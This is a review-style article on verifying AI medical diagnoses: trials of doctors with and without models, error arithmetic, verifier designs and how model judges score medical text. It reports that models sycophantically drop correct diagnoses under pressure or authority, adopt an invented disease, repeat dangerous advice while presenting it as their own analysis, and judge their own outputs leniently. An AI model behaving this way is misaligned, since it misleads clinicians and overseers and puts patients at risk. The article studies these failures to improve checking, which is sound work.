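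Doctors can also trust a model too little. At a symposium in 2026, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure and 90% on another, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Yet seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

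Doctors who trust a model too much miss its errors, while too little trust leads them to overrule its correct answers. The best remedy for over-trust, or automation bias, is a blind check, in which the doctor diagnoses the case without seeing the model's answer. This is less practical because it would take ten minutes or more per case instead of five.

### Where models diagnose better than doctors

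The argument from redundancy begins with head-to-head comparisons between models and doctors. One is the study of o1 on Boston emergency records, described in the first section. Another tested MIRA, a model-based agent that can question the patient, order tests and prescribe drugs inside a simulated electronic health record. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that MIRA was nearly 88% accurate, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians. The cases came from real emergency departments, but MIRA questioned a simulated patient built from the notes.

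Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that most of the gap came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. MIRA and the physicians both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit, and the gap was smallest there. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the physicians. Some of its advantage may therefore come from having more information, which a hospital could also give its doctors by letting them order more tests.

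Models have an even greater advantage over doctors in diagnosing rare diseases, since few doctors have seen many of them. For *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of 40 such diseases from a Chinese registry. Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT-5.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of them (90%) correctly. Senior orthopaedic doctors averaged 58.7% and less senior ones 42.2%.

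The results were closer in the Boston clinic, where the doctors met their patients. Evaluators who did not know which was which found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the doctors', but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value. This comparison was also uneven, because AMIE had only a text chat to go on and most of the doctors had read AMIE's conversation before they saw the patient.

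The better models now beat most doctors at diagnosing written cases from the same text. It is less clear whether they would beat a doctor at the bedside. The argument that a doctor's check is redundant is therefore strongest for the kind of check that takes the least work, where a doctor reads what the model read and decides whether she agrees.

### Doctors who have the model's help

In several trials, doctors who checked a model's answer did worse than the model alone, even though they had its answer as well as their own judgement. The debate started with a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh, Gallo and co-authors. According to epocrates, physicians who could use the model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. One proposed explanation was that participants didn't know how to question the model, since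 about a third had never used generative AI.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix this in a follow-up, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which used the same cases and scoring. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. They gave 70 doctors up to six written cases in an hour. Some saw the model's analysis first. The others wrote their own answers, gave them to the model, and could revise them after reading its response.

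| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors with the model as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors with the model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors clearly did better with the model than without it, whether they saw its analysis first or second. The differences between these two arrangements, and between assisted doctors and the model alone, were too small for the trial to confirm. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

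When doctors in the second-opinion group reconsidered, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8% of the total). This shows that even a mostly helpful second opinion can make some answers worse. Because the model was checking the doctor, the scores aren't evidence of how well a doctor can correct a model. However, the doctors did sometimes catch the model's errors. One noticed that it had described the patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the model acknowledged the error.

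Anchoring also affected the model, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them first, and 3% when it had not. A hospital that wants two independent diagnoses should therefore keep each party from seeing the other's answer, whether the second party is a person or a program.

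Li and colleagues' rare-disease study allows a more direct comparison. After diagnosing all 40 cases alone, the doctors saw the suggestions of a model that had got 90% right, with a warning that these might be wrong. The senior doctors' accuracy rose from 58.7% to 83.3% and the less senior doctors' from 42.2% to 68.8%. But a doctor who had always copied the model's first choice would have scored 90%, so departing from it lowered the senior doctors' accuracy by about seven points on balance and the less senior doctors' by about 21. The doctors did both rounds on the same day, so some of the improvement might also come from seeing the cases twice.

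The pattern holds well beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. However, their conventional 2024 analysis of 106 older experiments had found much the same.

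That older analysis also suggests when a human partner is worth having. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations gained 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In the newer data, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. They also found that people gained more from AI that explained itself. This can be true even though explanations don't prevent automation bias. If explanations make people follow the AI more often, they will help on average when the AI is usually right, but do harm in the cases where it is wrong, which are the cases a verifier is supposed to catch.

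Some reviews are more optimistic. Most of the 140 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for teams of people and AI, but they usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured patient outcomes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* concludes that a physician and a machine together outperform either alone if the collaboration has the right structure. The trials above don't support that conclusion for written diagnosis. Wang and colleagues looked at studies that also tested the model alone and found that adding a clinician did not always improve on the model's performance.

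In all of these trials, the doctor's answer was final when she and the model disagreed, and there was no new information, such as a blood test result, to show which was right. The trials are good evidence against settling disagreements this way, but they don't show that the disagreements themselves were useless.

### When a weaker verifier still helps

A doctor who makes more mistakes than the model can still be right where the model is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed. Adding one person to a group of models, or one model to a group of people, made the group considerably more accurate because people and models tend to make different errors.

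Suppose a model and a doctor each diagnose the same 1,000 cases without seeing the other's answer. The model is wrong in 100 cases and the doctor in 200, including 60 that both get wrong. The doctor is then right in 40 of the 100 cases the model gets wrong, and the model is right in 140 of the 200 the doctor gets wrong. Both are right in 760 cases.

They disagree in at least the 180 cases where only one of them is wrong. They may also disagree in some of the 60 where both are, if they chose different wrong diagnoses. What the doctor's check is worth depends on what happens next:

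| Rule for disagreements | Errors left | Decisive tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's answer | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 150 | 0 |
| Take the doctor's answer | 200 | 0 |
| Run a test that settles the question | at most 60 | at least 180 |

If the doctor always overrides the model, her check doubles the number of errors to 200. If the model's answer always stands, the check only takes up her time. But if each disagreement leads to a decisive test, the same doctor cuts the model's errors by at least 40%. This works even if she is right less often than the model, as long as she disagrees with it in some of the cases where it is wrong.

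In place of a test, someone could look at both answers and choose. Let *p* be the share of the 180 disagreements in which this person picks the right answer. The number of errors left is then

60 + 180 × (1 − *p*),

assuming that nobody rescues the 60 cases where both are wrong. This is below 100 only if *p* is above 78%. The threshold is high because always siding with the model already gives the right answer in 140 of the 180 disagreements. A senior doctor who chose correctly in 70% of them would sound like a good arbiter, but she would leave 114 errors, more than the model made on its own.

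This may be part of what went wrong in the trials. The orthopaedic doctors themselves had to choose between their own first answer and the model's. Choosing the model's answer greatly improved their performance, but they didn't choose it often enough, or in the right cases, to match the model.

The result also depends on how often the model and the doctor err on the same cases. If all 100 of the model's errors were among the doctor's 200, every test between a right and a wrong answer would favour the model, and a doctor whose only role was to disagree would be almost redundant. If the errors were unrelated, about 20 would fall on the same cases (10% of 200), and testing every disagreement would leave at most 20 errors. This would take at least 260 tests, because the two would disagree more often.

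Automation bias reduces both the number of tests needed and the number of errors the doctor catches. Suppose she sees the model's answer first and adopts it in half of the 180 cases where she would otherwise have disagreed, regardless of who was right. The hospital then needs only 90 tests for these cases, but 20 of the 40 errors she would have exposed go unnoticed, so up to 80 remain. Anyone who looked only at how often the doctor and the model agree would think diagnosis had improved.

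In the original example, the 180 tests correct 40 errors, or four and a half tests for each correction. That is worthwhile if the test is a blood count and the error is a missed haemorrhage. It is harder to justify if each test is a scan with its own risks, and the other 140 tests only confirm the model's diagnosis. If the model's leading diagnosis for the breathless man is a clot but the doctor suspects a bleeding ulcer, the doctor has a good reason to order the blood count before anyone gives the patient blood thinners, even if the model's diagnoses are usually more accurate.

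This scheme is weak because a decisive test often doesn't exist. In the Boston clinic, 52 of the 98 final diagnoses rested on a doctor's judgement without a confirming test. When a complaint gets better by itself, waiting may be the only way to find out which diagnosis was right, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. In such cases, a disagreement can still be a reason to watch the patient more closely or to choose a treatment that is safe under either diagnosis, but it can't be counted as a correction.

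The same arithmetic applies if the second reader is a model instead of a doctor. A second model that made 200 errors, 60 of them shared with the first model, would lead to the same tests and leave the same number of errors, without taking ten minutes or more of a doctor's time for each of the 1,000 cases.

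## How a second model checks a diagnosis

Methods of checking a diagnosis with a second model differ mainly in what information that model receives. It may receive only the patient's notes, the notes and the first answer, or also something from outside, such as a guideline or a new test result. For the breathless man, a check is useful only if it can raise the possibility of the bleeding ulcer.

### Asking the same model again

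In the simplest check, a person or a script replies to the diagnosis with "Are you sure?", and the same model either repeats its answer or gives a new one. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on written cases with ten language models, and cites *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (Samsel, Dharma and co-authors) as the original study. The question contained no new clinical information, but the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, so their overall accuracy fell.

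Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and, when questioned, abandons 10% of its right answers. It loses 80 correct diagnoses, so it must correct 80 of its 200 errors, or 40%, to keep its accuracy the same. In general, a model that is right in a share *a* of cases must correct errors at *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate at which it abandons right answers. This multiple rises from four at 80% accuracy to nine at 90%, because a more accurate model has more right answers to lose and fewer errors to correct.

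Asking a model "Are you sure?" also hints at disagreement, because people seldom ask it when they agree. Language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user regardless of the evidence.

Some models don't change their answers when questioned. In *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, several older models answered 40 questions on subjects such as medical ethics and patient safety. When asked "Are you sure?", OpenAI's o1-preview changed 12 answers, and its score fell from 90% to 78%. The other models never changed an answer, so their scores stayed the same.

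The changes that o1-preview made might have been more useful as signs of possible errors than as corrections. About three in four ended in a wrong answer. Judging by these rounded figures, roughly eight right answers seem to have become wrong, three wrong ones became right, and one wrong answer was replaced by another. The model would then have changed practically all of its four wrong answers when questioned, but only eight of its 36 right ones. Four errors are far too few to rely on, and the answers weren't diagnoses, but a hospital that uses this check should probably review the case when the model changes its answer, and ignore the new answer.

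A model's answer to the same question can also vary by chance from one run to the next. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adjusts for this noise when measuring how far models shift toward a user's views. A hospital can also use the noise by running the model several times, without showing it the earlier answers, and counting how often each diagnosis comes up. A diagnosis that appears in 11 of 20 runs deserves less trust than one that appears in all 20. But if the model misreads the man's notes in the same way every time, it will name a clot in all 20.

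### A second model that diagnoses blind

In a blind check, the second model gets the same notes as the first and writes its own list of diagnoses. A program or a third model then compares the two answers and flags the case if they don't match.

The result of the check depends a good deal on what counts as a match. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had eight models diagnose 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running some at several levels of reasoning effort for a total of 21 versions. Working blind, the models shared at least three diagnoses with an expert's list in 65.8% of runs and none in only 2.8%. Flagging a case only when the two lists have no diagnosis in common would therefore flag very few cases, whereas a rule based on the leading diagnosis alone would flag many in which the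 lists just rank the same diseases differently.

A model can make mistakes even when judging whether two phrases name the same disease. *ROUNDS*, the test of how models revise their diagnoses after advice, used GPT-5-mini to match free-text answers to listed diseases. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions. It rarely missed a valid match, but the residents confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted. A program this lenient would record some real disagreements between two models' diagnoses as agreement, and the errors behind them would go unnoticed.

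Keeping the verifier blind can be difficult. If the first model has already written "suspected embolism" in the notes, or a nurse has ordered a scan of the lung vessels because of its answer, the verifier can infer its diagnosis from the record. The hospital would have to give the verifier the record as it stood before the first model answered.

### A second model that sees the first answer

A verifier that sees the first answer can also examine the reasons behind it. If the first model's diagnosis of a clot was based on the man's fast pulse, the verifier can generate the objection that blood loss also speeds up the pulse. A doctor can look into that objection, which makes it more useful than a bare mismatch between two answers. The weakness of this design is that the first answer influences the verifier.

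Lopez and colleagues measured that influence. After each model had diagnosed a case blind, they gave it the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and told it to do its own analysis anyway. In one version, an expert clinician's list included the right diagnosis, and the models listed it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had blind. In the other, the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, and the models listed it 5.4 points less often.

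This trade-off looks good for a model that advises a doctor, but worse for a verifier. The 20-point gain occurs when the first answer is right and the verifier only has to leave it alone, so it mostly means fewer false alarms. Lopez and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the gain came from copying. The 5-point loss occurs when the first answer is wrong, and those are the errors a verifier has to catch.

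The effect of misleading advice also varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an old model, listed the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often after receiving it. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off, but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

Models also copy misleading recommendations about what to do next. Of the recommendations that independent clinicians had rated as capable of leading to death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. A reader may not notice the copying, because the model presents what it copied as its own analysis.

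ROUNDS isolates the effect of who gives the advice. Seven models received 1,035 cases piece by piece and diagnosed each one. They were then told that either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training favoured a different, incorrect diagnosis, and had to reconsider without any new findings. The table shows accuracy on the 600 cases that came from medical examinations.

| Model | No advice | Wrong advice from neighbours | Wrong advice from clinicians |
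|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | 70.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.3% | 52.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 64.2% | 60.3% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 37.7% | 17.5% |
| Med42-70B | 56.4% | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Med42-8B | 48.8% | 42.2% | 7.7% |

The first column comes from separate runs with slightly different instructions, so small differences from it mean little. The last four models, which deferred to the clinicians most, are medical models that a hospital might consider first for this job. The source accounts for only part of the gap between neighbours and clinicians, because other wording differed too. When the researchers changed only how they described the source to GPT-5-mini, the gap was about seven points (71.8% compared with 64.9%).

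Better-known chatbots show the same pattern in dental imaging. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, ChatGPT diagnosed 57.5% of 200 cases correctly. Its accuracy fell to 43.5% when the question included a wrong diagnosis as a suggestion, and to 28.5% when the suggestion came from an authority. For Gemini, the figures were 65.0%, 53.0% and 32.5%. Models can also accept a suggested disease that doesn't exist. In one example in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient mentioned "Vorliera syndrome", which the researchers had invented, and within one turn Gemma-3-27B replaced its correct leading diagnosis with the invented one.

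More recent models seem less likely to change their answers under pressure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* tested five of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on 200 invented cases, with challenges from nine characters, some of them authorities. The models gave in to the challenge in 7.1% of responses. But the cases concerned treatment, and the baseline answers were unanimous and correct, so these answers were probably easy to defend. Models would probably give in more often when a diagnosis is uncertain.

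All these experiments presented the suggestion as coming from a person. A verifier may defer less to another model, and a hospital can withhold the source of the first answer. It can also tell the verifier that the first answer is uncertain. When Lopez and colleagues told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the clinician was unsure, the models regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading advice and still benefited from expert advice.

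Having the verifier write down its own diagnosis before it sees the first answer may not be enough. The models in ROUNDS did this and still abandoned correct diagnoses when someone suggested a wrong one. It would be safer for a program to store the blind diagnosis and compare it with the first answer, so that the model has no chance to change its diagnosis to match. The verifier can then see and criticise the first answer, as long as nothing it writes at that stage erases the recorded disagreement.

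### Checking what the disease requires

VeriDx gives the verifier a profile of each disease that sets out what anyone proposing that diagnosis should have checked. The profile contains the disease's typical picture, findings for or against it, other diseases that resemble it, information that may still be missing, the tests needed, and the conditions for treating the diagnosis as settled. Physicians reviewed the profiles, which Cao and Chen drew from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on lung disease.

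VeriDx first extracts the proposed diseases, cited evidence and planned tests from the model's answer. It then finds each disease's profile by name, allowing for synonyms and near matches, and compares the profile's requirements with the patient's record. It marks each requirement as satisfied, unresolved or violated. For the breathless man, a proposed diagnosis of pulmonary embolism would require imaging, a risk assessment and a check for other causes of breathlessness. The imaging requirement would be unresolved because nobody has scanned him yet.

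Cao and Chen treat a missing finding as unresolved, not violated, so a blood count that nobody has ordered doesn't count as normal. VeriDx can also revise the first answer within limits. It may add an important alternative, add a test or postpone the final diagnosis, but it may remove a disease only if the record contains explicit evidence against it. These limits make it hard for the verifier to switch to a new diagnosis through its own reasoning alone, as the models in ROUNDS did.

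At triage, though, almost every requirement is unresolved for every patient, whether the first answer is right or wrong. VeriDx would so give the doctor a good list of next steps but hardly any indication of which diagnoses are wrong. A hospital would also need a rule for when missing evidence should delay a decision.

The check is also limited by what the profiles contain. For example, the embolism profile might not list blood loss among the conditions that resemble a clot, since a bleeding ulcer is not a lung disease. A model could then meet every requirement and still miss the ulcer. If VeriDx misreads the first answer or matches a disease to the wrong profile, it will check the wrong things.

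Cao and Chen tested VeriDx on 188 complex lung cases. They revealed each case in three stages so that the model could use only what doctors knew at the time. They report that many diagnostic errors began when the model failed to meet a requirement earlier in its reasoning. In a simpler version, a model goes through fixed verification steps between its preliminary and final diagnosis. Bokov and colleagues cite a study of this by Shao and Zhang, in which accuracy improved moderately, though the gain varied by model, and some reasoning errors became less common.

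### Scoring how well the text fits the diagnosis

Another design involves no argument at all. A language model works by assigning probabilities to the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. One can therefore give it a patient's notes, follow them with the name of a disease, and measure how well it would have predicted that name. The usual measure is conditional perplexity. If the name has *n* tokens, and the model gives them the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each in view of the notes and the tokens before it, then

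perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A low perplexity means that, given the notes, the model assigned high probabilities on average to the tokens in the diagnosis's name. Suppose "pulmonary embolism" consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their product is 0.16, and the perplexity is 1/√0.16 = 2.5. If "bleeding gastric ulcer" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, its perplexity is about 12.6, so the notes seem to fit pulmonary embolism better.

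In 2026, Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues tested a second model as a checker on 392 published case reports, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. Three older models (GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2) had each listed up to ten diagnoses per case, and physicians had marked which were correct. A separate small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then scored each diagnosis against the case description, with the doctors' conclusions removed from the description.

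The 823 correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3, compared with 133.3 for the 10,875 incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The area under the curve was 0.666, meaning a randomly chosen correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than a randomly chosen incorrect one about two-thirds of the time, versus half by chance.

Within a single list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average incorrect one about 90% of the time, but a few incorrect diagnoses with very poor scores can make that average easy to beat. The score is only useful for choosing a diagnosis if it ranks the correct one ahead of the best-scoring incorrect one, and Hirosawa and colleagues found that it did not do so reliably.

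Perplexity would also make a poor verifier. If a hospital flagged every diagnosis with a perplexity above 43.3, the median for correct diagnoses, it would flag half of the correct ones. It would also miss more than a quarter of the wrong ones, because a quarter of them had a perplexity of 37.6 or less.

The score measures how well a disease's name fits the text, not whether the patient has the disease. The same disease can score differently under different names, and common phrases have an advantage over rare ones. "Pulmonary embolism" tends to follow descriptions of sudden breathlessness, so it can score well even when the diagnosis is wrong. A larger scoring model might do better, but it would still be limited to the notes.

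### Several models in discussion

Doctors often take a hard case to a group of colleagues, and several systems imitate this. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Nori et al., *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025), one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks the others' work. In each round, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Another model holds the full case record and reveals only what the panel asks for.

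On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the panel of five roles reached 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model. Practising doctors, working without colleagues, books or search engines, reached 20%. Comparing the panel with o3 alone is a better test of checking. Alone, o3 was right in about 79% of cases but spent more than three times as much on tests, so having the five roles argue saved a lot of money but added very little accuracy. A version that ran several panels and combined their answers reached 85.5%.

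MAI-DxO can also request new information, unlike a critic that only rereads the notes. In the breathless man's case, the role assigned to argue against the diagnosis of a clot could lead the panel to order a blood count.

Bokov and colleagues' AI Consilium works with fixed written cases instead. They used 300 published cases from the same journal, 110 to calibrate an LLM judge against physicians' ratings and 190 for the test. For each test case, a model first wrote a separate opinion in each of several specialist roles. A joint council then drafted a report from these opinions and revised it over several rounds. Eight models each did this twice per case, once in free form and once with a prescribed structure for the reasoning, which made 190 × 8 × 2 = 3,040 final reports.

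The judge scored the structured council reports higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest gains were in ranking the patient's problems, sticking to the facts and reasoning coherently. The choice of model affected quality more than the format did. GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component and reached consensus in the fewest rounds. But these scores measure the quality of the reports, which can improve on every criterion without the council catching a wrong diagnosis. A low number of rounds may only show that outputs from the same model agree quickly.

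#### Computation or discussion

A council also involves many more attempts at the case than a single opinion, and more attempts can raise accuracy even without discussion. Suppose a model names the right disease in 70% of its runs on a particular case. If someone runs it five times independently, the right disease wins a majority about 84% of the time. On a case where the model is right in only 30% of runs, the right disease wins a majority about 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more consistent, whether it is usually right or usually wrong about a case, and raises its overall accuracy if it is usually right about most cases.

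A fair test of discussion between models would give a single model the same number of attempts and take its most common answer. Bokov and colleagues cite such comparisons from outside medicine, which suggest that debate has a much smaller advantage over repeated sampling than over a single answer. They also cite a large test by Liu and co-authors, in which medical systems that worked through a case in many steps were only moderately more accurate than plain models, although they used more than ten times as much text and took more than twice as long. AI Consilium does not show whether its results came from discussion or from extra computation, since its council used more computation than the specialist opinion it was compared with.

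Giving the agents different roles may help less than it seems to. Telling a model to act as a cardiologist adds nothing to its knowledge of the heart, and Bokov and colleagues note that studies of such role prompts have had mixed results.

#### Losing a correct minority

Suppose five agents read the breathless man's notes, four name a clot and one names a bleeding ulcer. Each then reads the others' answers and reconsiders. The agent that named the ulcer is right, but the other four all sound confident, and it may well switch. If it does, the council reports a unanimous diagnosis of a clot, and readers of the report can't tell that any agent considered an ulcer. Bokov and colleagues cite work on this problem by Cui and co-authors, who propose methods that do not require agents to agree.

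A vote would also have chosen the clot as the diagnosis, but a four-to-one result records the disagreement. A hospital could then decide to order a blood count whenever one agent names a condition that the standard treatment would make worse. Discussion can erase the disagreement that would prompt the test.

A minority opinion does have some influence on models. ROUNDS also gave them written descriptions of five clinicians who disagreed, and varied how many supported the right diagnosis. Accuracy rose with each additional supporter, even when the majority stayed the same. Counting opinions this way is reasonable if they are independent, but if they come from five copies of one model, four may agree because they share the same mistake.

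### The designs side by side

| Design | Does the verifier see the first answer? | Cost per case | Evidence from outside the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model asked "Are you sure?" | Yes | One short reply | None |
| Same model run afresh several times | No | One diagnosis per run | None |
| Second model diagnoses blind | No | One diagnosis and a comparison | None |
| Second model criticises the answer | Yes | One reply | None, unless it can search or order tests |
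| VeriDx | Yes | Extraction and checking, after someone has built the profiles | Guidelines |
| Conditional perplexity | Only the name of the disease | One pass through a small model | None |
| AI Consilium | Each role starts alone, then sees the rest | Several opinions and rounds of revision | None |
| MAI-DxO | Yes, the roles share their work | Many rounds, plus the tests | Test results |

Most of these designs recheck the same notes, so they can at best catch a misreading or an overlooked alternative diagnosis. VeriDx adds medical knowledge about what to look for, and MAI-DxO can obtain more facts about the patient.

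Several of these designs are inexpensive enough to combine. A second model could diagnose every case without seeing the first model's answer, while a program records whether the two diagnoses match. When they differ, or when a mistake would be dangerous, a critic could compare the first diagnosis with a disease profile and name the test most likely to confirm it or rule it out.

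## How often model verifiers catch wrong answers

A model verifier is useful only if it catches errors, but many studies instead report how often it agrees with doctors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of models that judge medical text. Where researchers had compared the model with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, though it varied considerably by task.

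Agreement is a poor guide, as the first section showed: a verifier that passes all of 100 answers agrees with the truth on 95 of them if five are wrong. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the verifier's sensitivity and *f* its false alarm rate. Then

agreement = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*).

When *p*, the share of answers that are wrong, is 5%, catching every error instead of none raises accuracy by only five percentage points. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that reviews 100 notes, missing five unsafe ones and wrongly flagging five safe ones. It agrees with clinicians on 90 notes regardless of how many are unsafe, but its sensitivity is 90% if 50 are unsafe and zero if only five are.

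Researchers often correct agreement for chance, but different corrections can give a useless verifier very different scores. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the expected agreement. For a verifier that passes every answer here, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives the same verifier 0.95.

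*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at a German university hospital. In one task, the models looked for clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. They caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, yet their median agreement score (AC1) was about 0.84. The model that caught 90% had the lowest AC1, 0.52. A hospital choosing by AC1 would have rejected that model, perhaps with some reason, since it probably also raised more false alarms.

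### Grading against a rubric

Model judges agree most closely with doctors when they have a written description of what a good answer contains. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, which produced a collection of scores called GRAND-ROUNDS, eight models graded answers with only the published rubrics as guidance. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that matched the physicians on the Boston emergency cases, also matched them on a set of teaching cases. On difficult published cases, the best model, GPT-5, agreed with physicians 87% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 92% of the time.

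No model was best on every type of case. On cases with a detailed 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the physicians' score 68% of the time, about as often as physicians matched each other (67%). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 matched it only 28–30% of the time. A hospital that had chosen Claude for its results on emergency cases could not have predicted this from those results. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking has probably changed, but hospitals still need to test a model judge on the task they will use it for.

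Fine-tuning on a few cases closed much of the gap. Buckley and colleagues built their own judge, PrecepTron, by training a smaller open-weight model (Qwen3-32B) further on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points across the five tasks and reached the level of agreement between physicians on three of them. Putting scored examples into the untrained model's instructions was less reliable, and on the teaching cases it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%.

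Even here, some failures did not show up in the agreement figures. On the Boston cases, training raised PrecepTron's agreement but lowered its kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. When the researchers skipped a training step that balances common and rare scores, the model drifted towards giving the most common scores, and kappa on the teaching cases fell from 0.72 to 0.51 while agreement hardly changed.

A judge's scores can also match physicians' scores on a rubric that is too easy. When GPT-5 read only about the first 40 words of each published case, PrecepTron marked it correct in 42% of cases if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere on a list of ten, but in 12% if it had to be the leading diagnosis.

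Clear categories help too. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model and physicians sorted an AI's replies to surgical patients' questions using the same four categories. They agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85, so the model can't have reached that agreement by always choosing the most common category.

Model judges did worse without a rubric or a reference answer. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers to real questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models, and the three models then judged the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but not on the order of the rest. On a scale from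 −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), the match was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Pooling the three judges gave −0.07.

These correlations are rough because each ranking has only four systems, so swapping two adjacent systems changes the correlation by a third. The physicians weren't a very reliable standard either, since two of them comparing the same pair of answers agreed about three quarters of the time.

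### Preference for a model's own answers

GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. The physicians had ranked it last on all five of their criteria. A verifier that favours its own answers would be a poor check on a first answer from the same model, because it would tend to pass answers that other judges would question.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found a similar pattern. A program deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, and four models replied to what was left. The same four models then judged all 200 replies solely on whether they admitted that information was missing or asked for it, with no reference answer. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average.

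GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other models' replies, which explains part of that gap. After allowing for this, Afrasyab put its preference for its own replies at about 11 percentage points. That estimate was too uncertain to confirm a preference for GPT-5.5 alone, but the preference across all four models was statistically significant. It was also large enough to matter to a buyer. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-best result of the four, while the other judges put the figure at 30%, close to the worst.

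Other tests found less of this preference, or none. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference in three models on four tasks, perhaps because a detailed rubric leaves less room for subjective judgment. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), five models and six clinicians rated answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured answers from its own model family, GPT-5 did so slightly, and MedGemma, a medical model, rated answers from related models lower. The clinicians showed the strongest preference, favouring answers written by other clinicians. That may be bias, or the local clinicians' answers may have been better.

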